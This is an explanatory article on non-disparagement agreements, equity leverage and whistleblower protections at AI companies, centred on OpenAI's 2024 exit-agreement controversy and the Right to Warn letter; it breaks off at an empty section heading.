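# Release from non-disparagement agreements and whistleblower policies at AI developers

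## What can stop an AI company's employee from speaking about risks?

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which one party promises not to criticise the other. Employers in many industries ask departing staff to sign one. The practice drew public attention at advanced AI companies in May 2024, when reporters revealed that OpenAI had tied such promises to equity that its staff had already earned. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. Over the following two and a half years, some AI developers dropped similar terms and published whistleblower policies, which are written rules for how staff can report a concern, while others did neither.

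Employees bound by these agreements often know things that outsiders cannot. Staff who test a new model before its release, for example, may learn of a danger before any regulator or customer could. Whether they can disclose it depends on what they signed, how much of their wealth the company still controls, and whether the danger involves a breach of law. The last condition matters because until 2026 American law protected few other disclosures.

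### What the contracts forbid

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids revealing confidential information, such as the design of an unreleased model or the results of internal tests. It can also forbid mentioning that another agreement exists. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even when the criticism is true and reveals no secret.

A non-disparagement clause can prohibit criticism that an NDA allows. For example, a former employee who writes online that the testing described in the company's published safety report was careless breaches a non-disparagement clause, but not the NDA, because the facts are already public. A former employee who tells a friend that the company's next model is superb and will come out in March breaks the NDA without disparaging anyone.

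Under a non-disparagement agreement, truth is often no defence. National Law Review's *Negotiating and Enforcing Anti-Disparagement Clauses*, a primer for employers, explains that courts read "disparaging" much more broadly than "defamatory". In its example, former employees had promised in a settlement not to disparage their old employer. They then told others, accurately, that the employer was under investigation for insurance fraud and other crimes, and the Georgia Court of Appeals upheld a judgment against them.

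That ruling is hard to reconcile with the statement in Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren’t gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs* (2023) that these agreements usually don't cover knowledge of something illegal. An employee may well be able to report to the authorities safely but not to speak to anyone else. Some states limit the clauses further. In California, according to the attorney Shen (2024), in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story*, a non-disparagement clause cannot stop an employee from speaking about discrimination, harassment or retaliation at work, but a concern that a model is dangerous doesn't fall into any of these categories.

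Staff commonly sign an NDA when they are hired, because they will handle secrets from the first week, though a company may also ask for one when it settles a dispute. Hiring papers can also include a non-disparagement clause, according to The Muse, a careers site. More often, the clause appears in the exit agreement that a company gives departing employees to sign. Exit agreements usually contain a general release, in which the employee gives up the right to sue. Amy Spurling, a human-resources veteran, told Fortune that she had never seen a release without a non-disparagement clause.

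The company has to give something in exchange for the signature, and in a layoff that is severance pay. An employee who refuses to sign gives up the severance but loses nothing they already owned. Spurling also advised staff to ask for a mutual agreement, which would also bind the company. Employers have reason to hesitate, because the National Law Review primer warns that a loosely drafted mutual clause could make the company liable for a remark by any employee, including those who have never heard of the agreement.

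Companies seldom take these clauses to court. The harm from a critical remark is hard to quantify, so some contracts set a sum in advance, but a judge may refuse to enforce it if it is high enough to look like a penalty. Monitoring and suing former staff also costs money. Fortune concluded that for ordinary workers the agreement is often more of a scare tactic, and that lawsuits are more likely against executives. A company that still controls a former employee's savings is in a much stronger position, because it doesn't have to sue.

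### Why equity gives a private company a hold

AI developers pay their staff partly in equity, a share in the company. This equity vests, meaning that employees earn it in portions as they continue to work there, usually over several years. An employee who resigns normally keeps the vested equity and forfeits the rest.

Former employees of a listed company can ordinarily sell their vested shares through a broker, but there is no such market for a private company's shares. OpenAI's shares cannot be freely traded because the company is unlisted (Walter, 2026, *OpenAI-Aktie*). Its staff have mostly had to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which a private company's equity holders can sell for cash.

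OpenAI has let its staff sell shares several times. They sold $1.5 billion of shares in November 2024, at a company valuation of $157 billion, and $6.6 billion in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion. Outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank bought those shares. A 2026 sale came to roughly $7 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. This time OpenAI itself bought the shares, from current and former employees, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put the total cashed out by staff at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic at US$14 billion.

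For many employees, equity will be worth far more than any severance package, and a company that organises a sale of its shares can decide who takes part and how much each person may sell. Someone left out still owns the shares but may be unable to turn them into cash for years. The company can exclude people without suing them or proving to a judge that a remark harmed it. Some contracts also contain a clawback, which lets the company cancel or take back equity after it has vested. A severance agreement offers extra money for signing, but under a clawback an employee who refuses to sign, or who signs and later speaks, risks losing pay for work already done.

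A stock-market listing reduces an AI company's power over former employees who hold its shares. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell all their shares, but employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day (The Tech Portal, 2026, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*). Once such a waiting period ends, a former employee with vested shares can sell them on the open market without an invitation to a tender offer. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential papers for a listing, but Mint cited reports that the listing might slip to 2027.

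### What the law protected before 2026

Most Americans work "at will", which means their employer may dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law or contract forbids that reason. An employee whose company punishes her for a warning therefore has to find a statute that makes the warning a protected disclosure, which is a report that the law forbids her employer to punish her for making. Such punishment, such as dismissal or demotion, is called retaliation.

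OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in California, where Labor Code *Section 1102.5* (2024) prohibits employers from retaliating against an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a statute or regulation, even if she is mistaken. She may report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct it. Employers also may not adopt rules that prevent such reports. An employer that violates the section owes the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation on top of other remedies, and the court can add her lawyer's fees.

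The section covers even complaints made only inside the company, but its limits matter more for AI. It does not list journalists or the general public as recipients. It also exempts an employer's rules on trade secrets and its action against employees who break them, and an AI developer can plausibly describe much of what a safety researcher knows as a trade secret. The most important limit is that the report must concern a breach of law. California's workplace notice, in the version displayed by CSUDH, a state university, adds unsafe working conditions, but only with reference to the safety or health of employees, which does not clearly cover a model that endangers people outside the company.

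Federal protection that could reach AI companies came largely from securities law, which exists to protect investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, enforces Rule 21F-17. The rule, titled *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating with the SEC's staff about a possible violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against that person.

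The SEC has applied the rule to documents that departing employees sign. Mondaq's *Has the SEC Put the Proverbial Horse Before the Cart* describes a settled case in which an employer paid separation money only to staff who signed a statement that they had filed no complaint with any federal agency. The SEC treated this requirement as a violation even though the statement did not forbid future complaints. An AI company's NDA therefore cannot lawfully stop an employee from reporting to the SEC. But the report must concern a securities matter, such as the company telling investors that it had run safety tests it had skipped. If the company ran the tests, described them honestly and released a hazardous model anyway, the employee probably has no securities matter to report.

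Even employees whose contracts allow them to speak may not be protected from being fired for it. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act forbids retaliation against people who report securities violations. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, reported possible violations to senior management. The company fired him, and he sued under Dodd-Frank (MTSU, *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*). The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him on 21 February 2018 (SCOTUSblog, *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*). The statute defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and Somers had given it only to his superiors.

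An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, protects some internal reports, but it is weaker than Dodd-Frank. *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (Vanatko, 2018), written for Congress, explains that an employee using Sarbanes-Oxley must first go through an administrative process, while Dodd-Frank lets her sue in federal court immediately, gives her more time to do so and doubles her back pay. Sarbanes-Oxley also mainly covers companies with publicly traded securities, which OpenAI does not have.

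The ruling made the order of reporting important. Dodd-Frank protects an employee who has reported to both the SEC and her manager, even if the company punishes her for what she told the manager, but it does not protect an employee who has told only her manager. According to figures the SEC gave the Court, about 80% of the people who received its whistleblower awards in 2016 had reported internally before going to the regulator.

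A hypothetical case shows the gaps between these rules. A researcher in San Francisco tests whether a new model could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen. She concludes that it could and that the safeguards are too weak. Her managers disagree and release the model, which no statute forbids.

If the employee objects to her manager, Section 1102.5 does not protect her, because she has no reason to think anyone broke the law. Writing to the SEC would not help either, because the company has not deceived investors. Giving the test results to a newspaper would breach her NDA. If she resigned and shared only her opinion, with no confidential facts, she would still breach any non-disparagement clause in her exit agreement. Under the law as it stood before 2026, the company could dismiss her for raising her concern about the pathogen even if she was right.

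In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, comments written at the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) argued that California already protected reports of law-breaking, so a new statute that did only that for AI staff would likely be redundant. They saw a need to protect reports of dangers that break no law. Legislators had existing laws to use as models. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects government employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Railway workers are protected when they report a hazardous condition in good faith, and Illinois has a comparable rule for dangers to employees or the public.

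One worry about such laws is that danger is more a matter of judgement than illegality is, and staff at an AI company disagree about it daily. Under the existing statutes, protection depends on how serious and specific the danger is, and on whether the employee's belief was reasonable or in good faith. Bullock and Arnold objected to an alternative rule that would protect an employee only if the risky conduct also broke the company's own policy. Under that rule, a company could reduce its exposure by promising less. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, filled part of the gap.

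### What a company's own policy adds

A company can promise employees protection that the law does not provide. Its whistleblower policy typically tells staff which concerns they may report and to whom, whether they can report anonymously, and who will examine the report. The policy may name an internal channel, such as a hotline, and external ones that lead to a regulator. It normally also includes a commitment not to retaliate, which the company can extend to employees who report dangers that involve no lawbreaking. On paper, such a policy could protect the San Francisco researcher when no statute did.

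A promise in an internal policy may be worth little in court. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI insiders, explains in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that such a policy creates no enforceable right unless it does so explicitly and the employment contract does not take that right away. American technology companies routinely include an at-will disclaimer, a sentence that preserves their freedom to dismiss employees. If an employee sued over a broken promise, the company could point to that sentence. An employee protected by a statute has a right to sue that does not depend on the policy's wording.

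When a company's legal department handles complaints, its lawyers owe their duty to the company, not to the person who complained. For this reason the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels. AIWI also cites a finding by Kohn and colleagues that in more than 90% of cases of company retaliation under the federal statutes, the employee had raised the concern internally. This is weaker evidence against internal reporting than it looks. If about 80% of whistleblowers report internally first, as among the SEC's award winners, they would make up most of the retaliation cases even if internal reporting were no riskier than going outside. Regardless of the statistic, an employee who relies on the policy alone should find out before she reports, preferably from her own lawyer, whether any statute covers her concern.

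## What did OpenAI's exit agreements say, and how were former employees released?

On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), which described an exit agreement that barred former OpenAI employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned from OpenAI that week. They had led its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The article offered an explanation for why hardly any former employees would comment on the resignations.

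After the report appeared, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He said the company had never used it and was changing the papers, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Four days later Piper published a second report in Vox, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), which drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

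### How the papers worked together

OpenAI paid equity as units, which gave staff a share in future profits. A holding company handled the units, and its incorporation documents set the terms. An employee who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose her vested units. The company could also reduce the vested units of anyone it dismissed to zero, and it had absolute discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

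The release that OpenAI gave departing employees was much longer than the usual waiver of claims that someone who read these terms on joining could reasonably expect to sign. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (aysja, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes its main clauses. The employee promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone, "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". She also promised not to interfere with the company's relations with its staff, suppliers and investors. A separate non-solicitation clause restricted her from luring people away from the company.

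The clause lists "disparaging" separately from "defamatory", so it plausibly covers true statements as well as false ones. The wording about harming OpenAI's reputation might let a former employee defend her criticism of a safety test by arguing that she meant to improve the test, but she would be making that argument in a lawsuit with her savings at stake.

The release also bound her to keep its terms confidential "now and forever", so she could not warn former colleagues about what they would have to sign when they left. Outsiders, who did not know about the promise, could easily take her silence to mean she had no serious complaints.

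In contract law, "consideration" is what each side gives the other. Vox found that OpenAI's only consideration in the agreement was vested equity, which the employee had already earned, with no severance pay. A lawyer could argue that the contract was void because OpenAI had given nothing new. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

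OpenAI also gave people little time to get such advice. The holding company's documents allowed 60 days, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative wrote that the company was "just doing things by the book" and that not signing "could impact your equity".

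According to aysja, OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements since at least 2017. A former employee from that year pointed out in the comments that OpenAI was then purely a non-profit, so he had no equity to lose. The threat to take away equity dates from 2019, when OpenAI began to grant it.

### Sign, refuse, or sign and speak

Suppose an engineer left OpenAI in early 2024 with vested units worth $3 million at the latest tender offer price. If she signed the release, she would keep the units but receive no other money. She could never publicly criticise the company or say that an agreement prevented her from doing so. She would still need OpenAI's permission to sell the units.

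If she refused, the papers allowed OpenAI to cancel her units after 60 days. She could then criticise the company, but only using public information, because the NDA she signed when hired remained in force. According to Vox, after one former employee refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new documents that replaced the warning that he would lose his units with one that he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

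If the engineer signed and later criticised OpenAI, she risked losing her units and, under the agreement, would also be liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" from the breach, with no upper limit. Investors then valued the company at about $80 billion. If OpenAI could persuade a court that her remark had reduced that value by 0.01 per cent, the damages would be $8 million, well over twice what her units were worth. Proving such a loss would have been difficult, and suing a former employee over a truthful safety warning would have harmed OpenAI's reputation more than most warnings. But if she relied on these obstacles to deter OpenAI from suing, she would be risking her family's finances.

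Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement. He wrote that he had quit OpenAI "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of ..." (artificial general intelligence, or AI generally smarter than humans). He estimated that the equity he was giving up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, and clarified that the family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up. He had not yet decided what to say about OpenAI, but he wanted to be able to criticise the company later. He remained under the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining. He said he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

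Because Kokotajlo had not signed, he had not promised to keep the agreement secret and could publicly confirm what refusing had cost him. Zvi (2024) wrote in *OpenAI*, a long commentary on the affair, that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. That is probably too strong, because aysja's post mentions three other former employees who either did not sign or never received the agreement.

Kokotajlo seems not to have lost his equity. OpenAI said later that month that it had never taken away vested equity, even from people who did not sign, which would include him. But he had declined to sign believing he would lose it, and others had signed because they believed the same threat. Because the threat was enough to get those signatures, OpenAI could truthfully say that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

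### What the executives had signed

The documents in the second Vox report made Altman's claim of ignorance harder to believe. OpenAI's separation letter told employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then the vice president in charge of personnel, had signed the letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and Piper found that all three signatures on the last page were his.

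Altman signed documents containing the provision he said he hadn't known about, which cancelled the vested units of people who did not sign a release. His signatures do not prove that he knew, because chief executives sign long legal documents that they have not read. The documents are weaker evidence that he knew about the non-disparagement clause. As Vox described them, they required a general release without setting out its contents. A careful reader would have learned that departing employees could lose their equity, but not that they had to promise silence to keep it. Gizmodo wrote that the leak suggested Altman did know, which is fair for the threat to equity but less so for the non-disparagement clause.

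In a message to staff, Kwon acknowledged that the provision had existed since 2019. He wrote that the team had caught it about a month earlier and that the delay was his fault. That would place the discovery around the second half of April, but documents with the old terms and Lightcap's signature were dated 29 April. OpenAI may have needed some weeks to redraft its contracts, but telling employees that the threat no longer applied would have taken much less time, and it did not do so until Vox had published.

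Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon replied with an apology for "the distress this has caused great people who have worked hard for us", but did not answer the question. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether Altman's statements contradicted the papers he had signed. On 22 May Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at the company's weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

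### The memo of 23 May

The next day OpenAI sent a memo to former employees and shared it with current ones. According to CNBC, which saw the memo, OpenAI acknowledged that former employees might have heard that they had to sign a release with a non-disparagement provision to keep their vested units. OpenAI wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It also promised not to enforce any other non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms that they had signed. In a statement, OpenAI said that it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and that it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

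OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. Ordinary staff had signed a one-sided promise, but senior people are more likely to be able to negotiate a mutual one. Piper later wrote that Sutskever had a mutual agreement, and that the OpenAI leaders who left to found its rival Anthropic probably did too.

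OpenAI could have released these people too while keeping its own promise not to criticise them. It may have kept the agreements in place because it would otherwise have been unable to criticise them in return if they attacked it. Because of the exception, some of the people who had seen the most of how the company's leaders made decisions stayed silent.

Andrew Carr, a former employee, posted the full memo on X, Ars Technica's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* reported. Someone immediately asked him whether it was legally binding, which is uncertain. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who heads research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, noted that her original agreement could be modified only in writing signed by both parties, whereas OpenAI had sent her an email. A court might still hold the company to a written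 assurance that people had relied on, but a former employee would have to go to court to find out.

The emails also differed. OpenAI told some recipients that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". This covered the whole contract, including the duty to keep it secret, but it stated only an intention, which OpenAI could change. The former employee from 2017 received a firmer but narrower promise. OpenAI wrote that it was "releasing" him from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions, and did not mention secrecy.

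He could therefore criticise OpenAI, but apparently could not reveal that he had ever promised not to criticise it. He wanted to tell people about his release and realised that this would reveal the agreement, so he wrote back to the personnel department for permission, which it gave him. Without that extra email, he said, he would have been more hesitant to speak, and others may have kept quiet for the same reason.

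### Why outsiders could not tell who was free

It was hard to tell who was still bound by the agreement, because those who were could not say so and those who had been released did not have to announce it. A week after the memo, aysja tried to get around this in a post, using a list of former OpenAI staff compiled with others. aysja estimated that over 500 people might have signed, but only five had publicly reported their release. Those whose status was unclear included people in senior AI policy and testing jobs, among them the head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute and the chief technology officer of its British counterpart.

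The post invited anyone free of the obligation to say so publicly. It called such statements canaries, after a practice among internet and telephone companies. American authorities can order these companies to hand over customer data and to keep the order secret. Some companies publish a statement that they have never received such an order, and delete it if one arrives. Nobody had published a statement in advance in OpenAI's case, so this version depends on enough freed people speaking up that the silence of the rest becomes noticeable.

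Silence is good evidence that a former employee is still bound only if most of those released say so. Suppose that 500 people signed, that OpenAI released 450 of them, and that one in ten of those released says so. Then 45 people speak and 455 stay silent, of whom 50 are still bound. The chance that a silent person is still bound is 11%, barely above the 10% for all signers. If nine in ten of those released spoke, it would be 53%. With only five people out of 500 speaking, a particular official's silence was almost no evidence of what she had signed.

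Piper offered better evidence in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the memo all told her that OpenAI had since released them, and many others later told her the same. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email. OpenAI had not reliably written to people who signed before 2019, but those she knew of had been released when they asked.

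If OpenAI had secretly left out half of the signers, the chance that six people picked at random had all been released would be below 2%, so a sham release is very unlikely. But if it had left out one in ten, that chance would be about 50%. Piper's sources weren't a random sample, although people who had talked to a reporter were unlikely to be the ones OpenAI most wanted to release. Her later confirmations strengthen the case that the release was wide, but they don't rule out that a few prominent people remained bound, a concern aysja kept raising.

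Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been under one of the agreements, thought the post exaggerated the problem. He argued that the interference clause was meant to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships, and that the post misread it as a ban on anything that might reduce the company's value. The post acknowledged his objection but did not concede it. Hilton also doubted that policy or testing jobs often require disparaging a company, and suspected that some people had signed without noticing the clause. Still, he called it "highly inappropriate" for OpenAI to have issued such agreements so widely.

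Hilton may well be right that the clause seldom changed what anyone did at work, but the secrecy did damage because it prevented signers from disclosing a conflict of interest. An official who owns OpenAI equity can declare it so that readers of her reports can take it into account. If she has also promised never to criticise the company and isn't allowed to reveal the promise, readers can't judge how much to trust a favourable assessment, even an honest one.

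Barnes's account suggests that removing the clause would not by itself make former staff outspoken. She had assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. In her experience, other things did more to stop researchers from criticising AI companies. NDAs covered anything they had observed inside, and companies could make life harder for critics' colleagues or decline to work with them. Many researchers also preferred to be seen as neutral experts. Barnes is only one person, and she had sold all her equity the year before, so the threat to vested units mattered less to her than to someone like Kokotajlo.

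### Access to share sales

OpenAI promised in the memo not to cancel units but, as CNBC and Bloomberg reported it, did not promise that their owners could sell them. Under the holding company's documents, OpenAI could still choose who took part in a tender offer. Vox had asked whether OpenAI used, or planned to use, this power to exclude former employees. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been "eligible to sell at the same price regardless of where they work" and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. The reply did not cover people who had refused to sign or who had criticised the company. Piper called on OpenAI to promise not to exclude anyone for either reason.

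Share sales became a pressing issue in June 2024, as current and former staff published the Right to Warn letter. CNBC (2024) reported on 11 June that OpenAI had held three tender rounds, in 2021, in 2023 and over the winter of 2023–24. Former employees could typically sell only months after current ones. Staff might also be able to donate equity in separate rounds, which the company planned to offer only to current employees.

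Former employees also had a lower sales limit in at least two rounds, $2 million compared with $10 million for current employees, according to a later report by CNBC (2024). The engineer with units worth $3 million could have sold only two-thirds of them in such a round, but could have sold them all as a current employee. Some former staff also worried about a provision that seemed to let OpenAI buy back their units at any time for "fair market value". Because the units had no market price, an owner would have had little basis for disputing the figure.

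That month, OpenAI told staff that current and former employees could now take part equally in its annual tender offers, and it withdrew the buy-back provision. It also stopped penalising people who had joined competitors, according to Fortune (2024). That penalty appears to conflict with the spokesperson's assurance in May that former employees could sell regardless of where they worked. Current employees may still have priority if more people want to sell than the buyers can accommodate, according to Best of AI, a site that summarises news reports.

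The later sales suggest that OpenAI kept its word on equal access. When it organised a tender offer at the end of 2024, Fortune noted that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares he still owned. Fortune (2025) reported that former employees were also among those planning to sell in the 2025 offer. However, equal access is only a company policy, so former employees who still hold units have to trust that OpenAI will not change it before they sell.

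## What did the Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC ask for?

The release of May 2024 freed most former OpenAI employees to criticise the company, but their NDAs stayed in force. On 4 June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind asked for much more in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to AIWI, the group grew out of conversations that began when Kokotajlo wrote about refusing to sign his exit agreement.

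Five former OpenAI employees signed the letter by name: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. So did Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six signatories, four who still worked at OpenAI and two who had left, signed anonymously. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi quotes Nanda as saying that he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or at Anthropic, his former employer. Nanda signed partly to show that the demands applied to every leading developer, not only to OpenAI.

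### Why the signatories wanted insiders to speak

The signatories argued that AI companies know much that outsiders do not, such as what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and they had financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments could supervise the companies effectively, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. The signatories added that whistleblower laws didn't help much because they focused on illegal acts.

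Hilton gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published plan for assessing dangerous capabilities in its models. He thought it was well drafted and thorough, but said the public would have no good way of telling if managers gave the responsible team too little time to carry it out. A team member who noticed could complain only to the company that had broken the commitment.

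Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, thought the signatories were too pessimistic about the law. About 45 states, including California, have public policy exceptions that limit an employer's freedom to dismiss people. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024), Kohn argued that these exceptions should cover an AI employee with a valid concern about a catastrophe, even if nobody had broken a law. If he is right, the San Francisco researcher who warned her managers about pathogens might have had a claim. But she would first have had to lose her job and then persuade a court that public policy protected her warning, when legislators had set very little policy on AI. Kohn was also talking about reports to the authorities, whereas the signatories wanted to be able to take their concerns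 to the public.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) complained that the group offered hardly any details of what the companies had done wrong, though it acknowledged that the signatories' confidentiality agreements might explain why. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times that day was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later admitted to an early test in India, which OpenAI's safety board had not approved, according to Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress.

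### What each principle would require of a company

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles, each covering a different kind of information. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explained how he understood them, using an imaginary developer called AICorp. He presented them as a direction for laws and company policies that would need more precise drafting.

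The first principle covers criticism that reveals nothing confidential. A company must not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. A developer would have to delete the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers, release everyone who had signed it, and let critics sell their shares on the same terms as everyone else. Saunders cited OpenAI as a bad example and noted that it had still not clarified whether it would exclude critics from share sales. OpenAI's release in May did not fully satisfy the principle, because it excluded mutual agreements and the principle makes no such exception.

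Under the second principle, a company must provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to report confidential information to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. AICorp would send each report to all its directors at once, to an official at a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if the matter fell within its remit, and to a technical expert at a government body without regulatory powers. No single recipient could then bury the report. Saunders contrasted this with a phone line to one director, who can tell who is calling and may want to keep an embarrassing concern quiet. He hoped the independent organisation would be credible enough to announce that it had received several concerns about a company's conduct, without disclosing the details.

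The third principle would let employees take concerns to the public too, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. Saunders defined these as information about how a system works that a competitor could use to copy it. Much confidential information falls outside this definition. For example, if managers say in internal meetings that they don't care whether their AI makes fair decisions, an employee could repeat this outside without helping any competitor. A company whose NDA covers everything non-public would therefore have to narrow it.

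The signatories also wanted companies to support a culture of open criticism. In Saunders's example, AICorp encourages employees to post monthly about progress and problems in its work on safety systems. It would break the principle by quietly reprimanding those who post anything negative, or by firing someone for a research paper that criticises the AI industry using only public information. The principle would not protect an employee who used the monthly post to complain about her manager.

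Under the fourth principle, a company must not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information related to a risk, including any trade secrets, "after other processes have failed". In Saunders's example, Eve, an employee of AICorp, reports a concern, and the company's policy gives it 30 days to tell her how it will address it. AICorp does not reply, so she talks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential information as possible. She would have no protection if she ignored a working channel and posted a rant containing intellectual property.

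The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public. A company that adopted the fourth principle in June 2024 without such a channel would have had to tolerate public disclosures immediately, so it would have had a reason to build one quickly.

### Should a company protect someone who publishes its secrets?

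Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist, but called the letter a serious error. In the exchange that Zvi reproduces, he objected that disclosing a leading developer's confidential information could be "outright dangerous", even with good intentions. The San Francisco researcher's results are an example of the problem, because a detailed account of how a model helps someone make a pathogen could also help a reader make one. Achiam also thought the policy would let safety staff disclose whatever they saw fit. He wanted to protect only discussions of risk that used no confidential material.

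He also worried about trust within the companies. He argued that employees who feared AGI had always been free to say so in public, and that the heads of the companies had even supported this, as long as nobody shared secrets. If safety researchers announced that they might break this condition, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and the researchers would lose the chance to stop a bad launch from inside.

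Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that product teams had invited her to discuss launches even though they knew she might delay one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that colleagues can tolerate objections raised in a meeting, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would treat someone who might talk to a newspaper afterwards.

The signatories put some limits on the principle. Employees should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily, and Saunders argued that they should never need to go public if their company's own process was fair and responsive. He and Ziegler saw the option of going public mainly as a way to make companies create a process that worked. This is the best argument for the principle, because a company can ignore its own hotline with few consequences if the people who use it have nowhere else to go.

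The limits do not settle who decides whether a process has failed. Suppose AICorp writes to Eve on the 29th day that its experts have examined her concern and disagree with her. It has replied in time, but she may think the reply is a whitewash. Saunders wanted companies not to retaliate against people who go public claiming that the process failed, which would leave the decision largely to Eve. If she is wrong, she has disclosed AICorp's secrets without good reason, and AICorp still cannot dismiss her. The independent organisation could have decided such cases, but the signatories did not propose this.

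Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI suggests that reporting even to the board could be risky. After a major security incident, he shared with the board a memo he had written about what he considered the company's weak security, and the personnel department warned him for this. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking, because he had sent a planning document to outside researchers, though he says he had removed the confidential parts. He also says the company told him that the security memo was why he was dismissed rather than just warned. This is his side of the story, but Zvi had seen no denial from OpenAI more than a week after Aschenbrenner told it.

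Zvi supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He doubted that anyone would believe a promise not to retaliate, and he expected the threat of leaks to do a lot of damage. He thought an employee who sees a true emergency should break the rules and accept the consequences. But he distinguished between firing her, taking her equity and suing her, and thought it highly reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue or blacklist her. This compromise answers much of Achiam's objection, because a company could stop sharing secrets with someone it no longer trusted but could not ruin her financially for giving a warning.

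### How the companies answered

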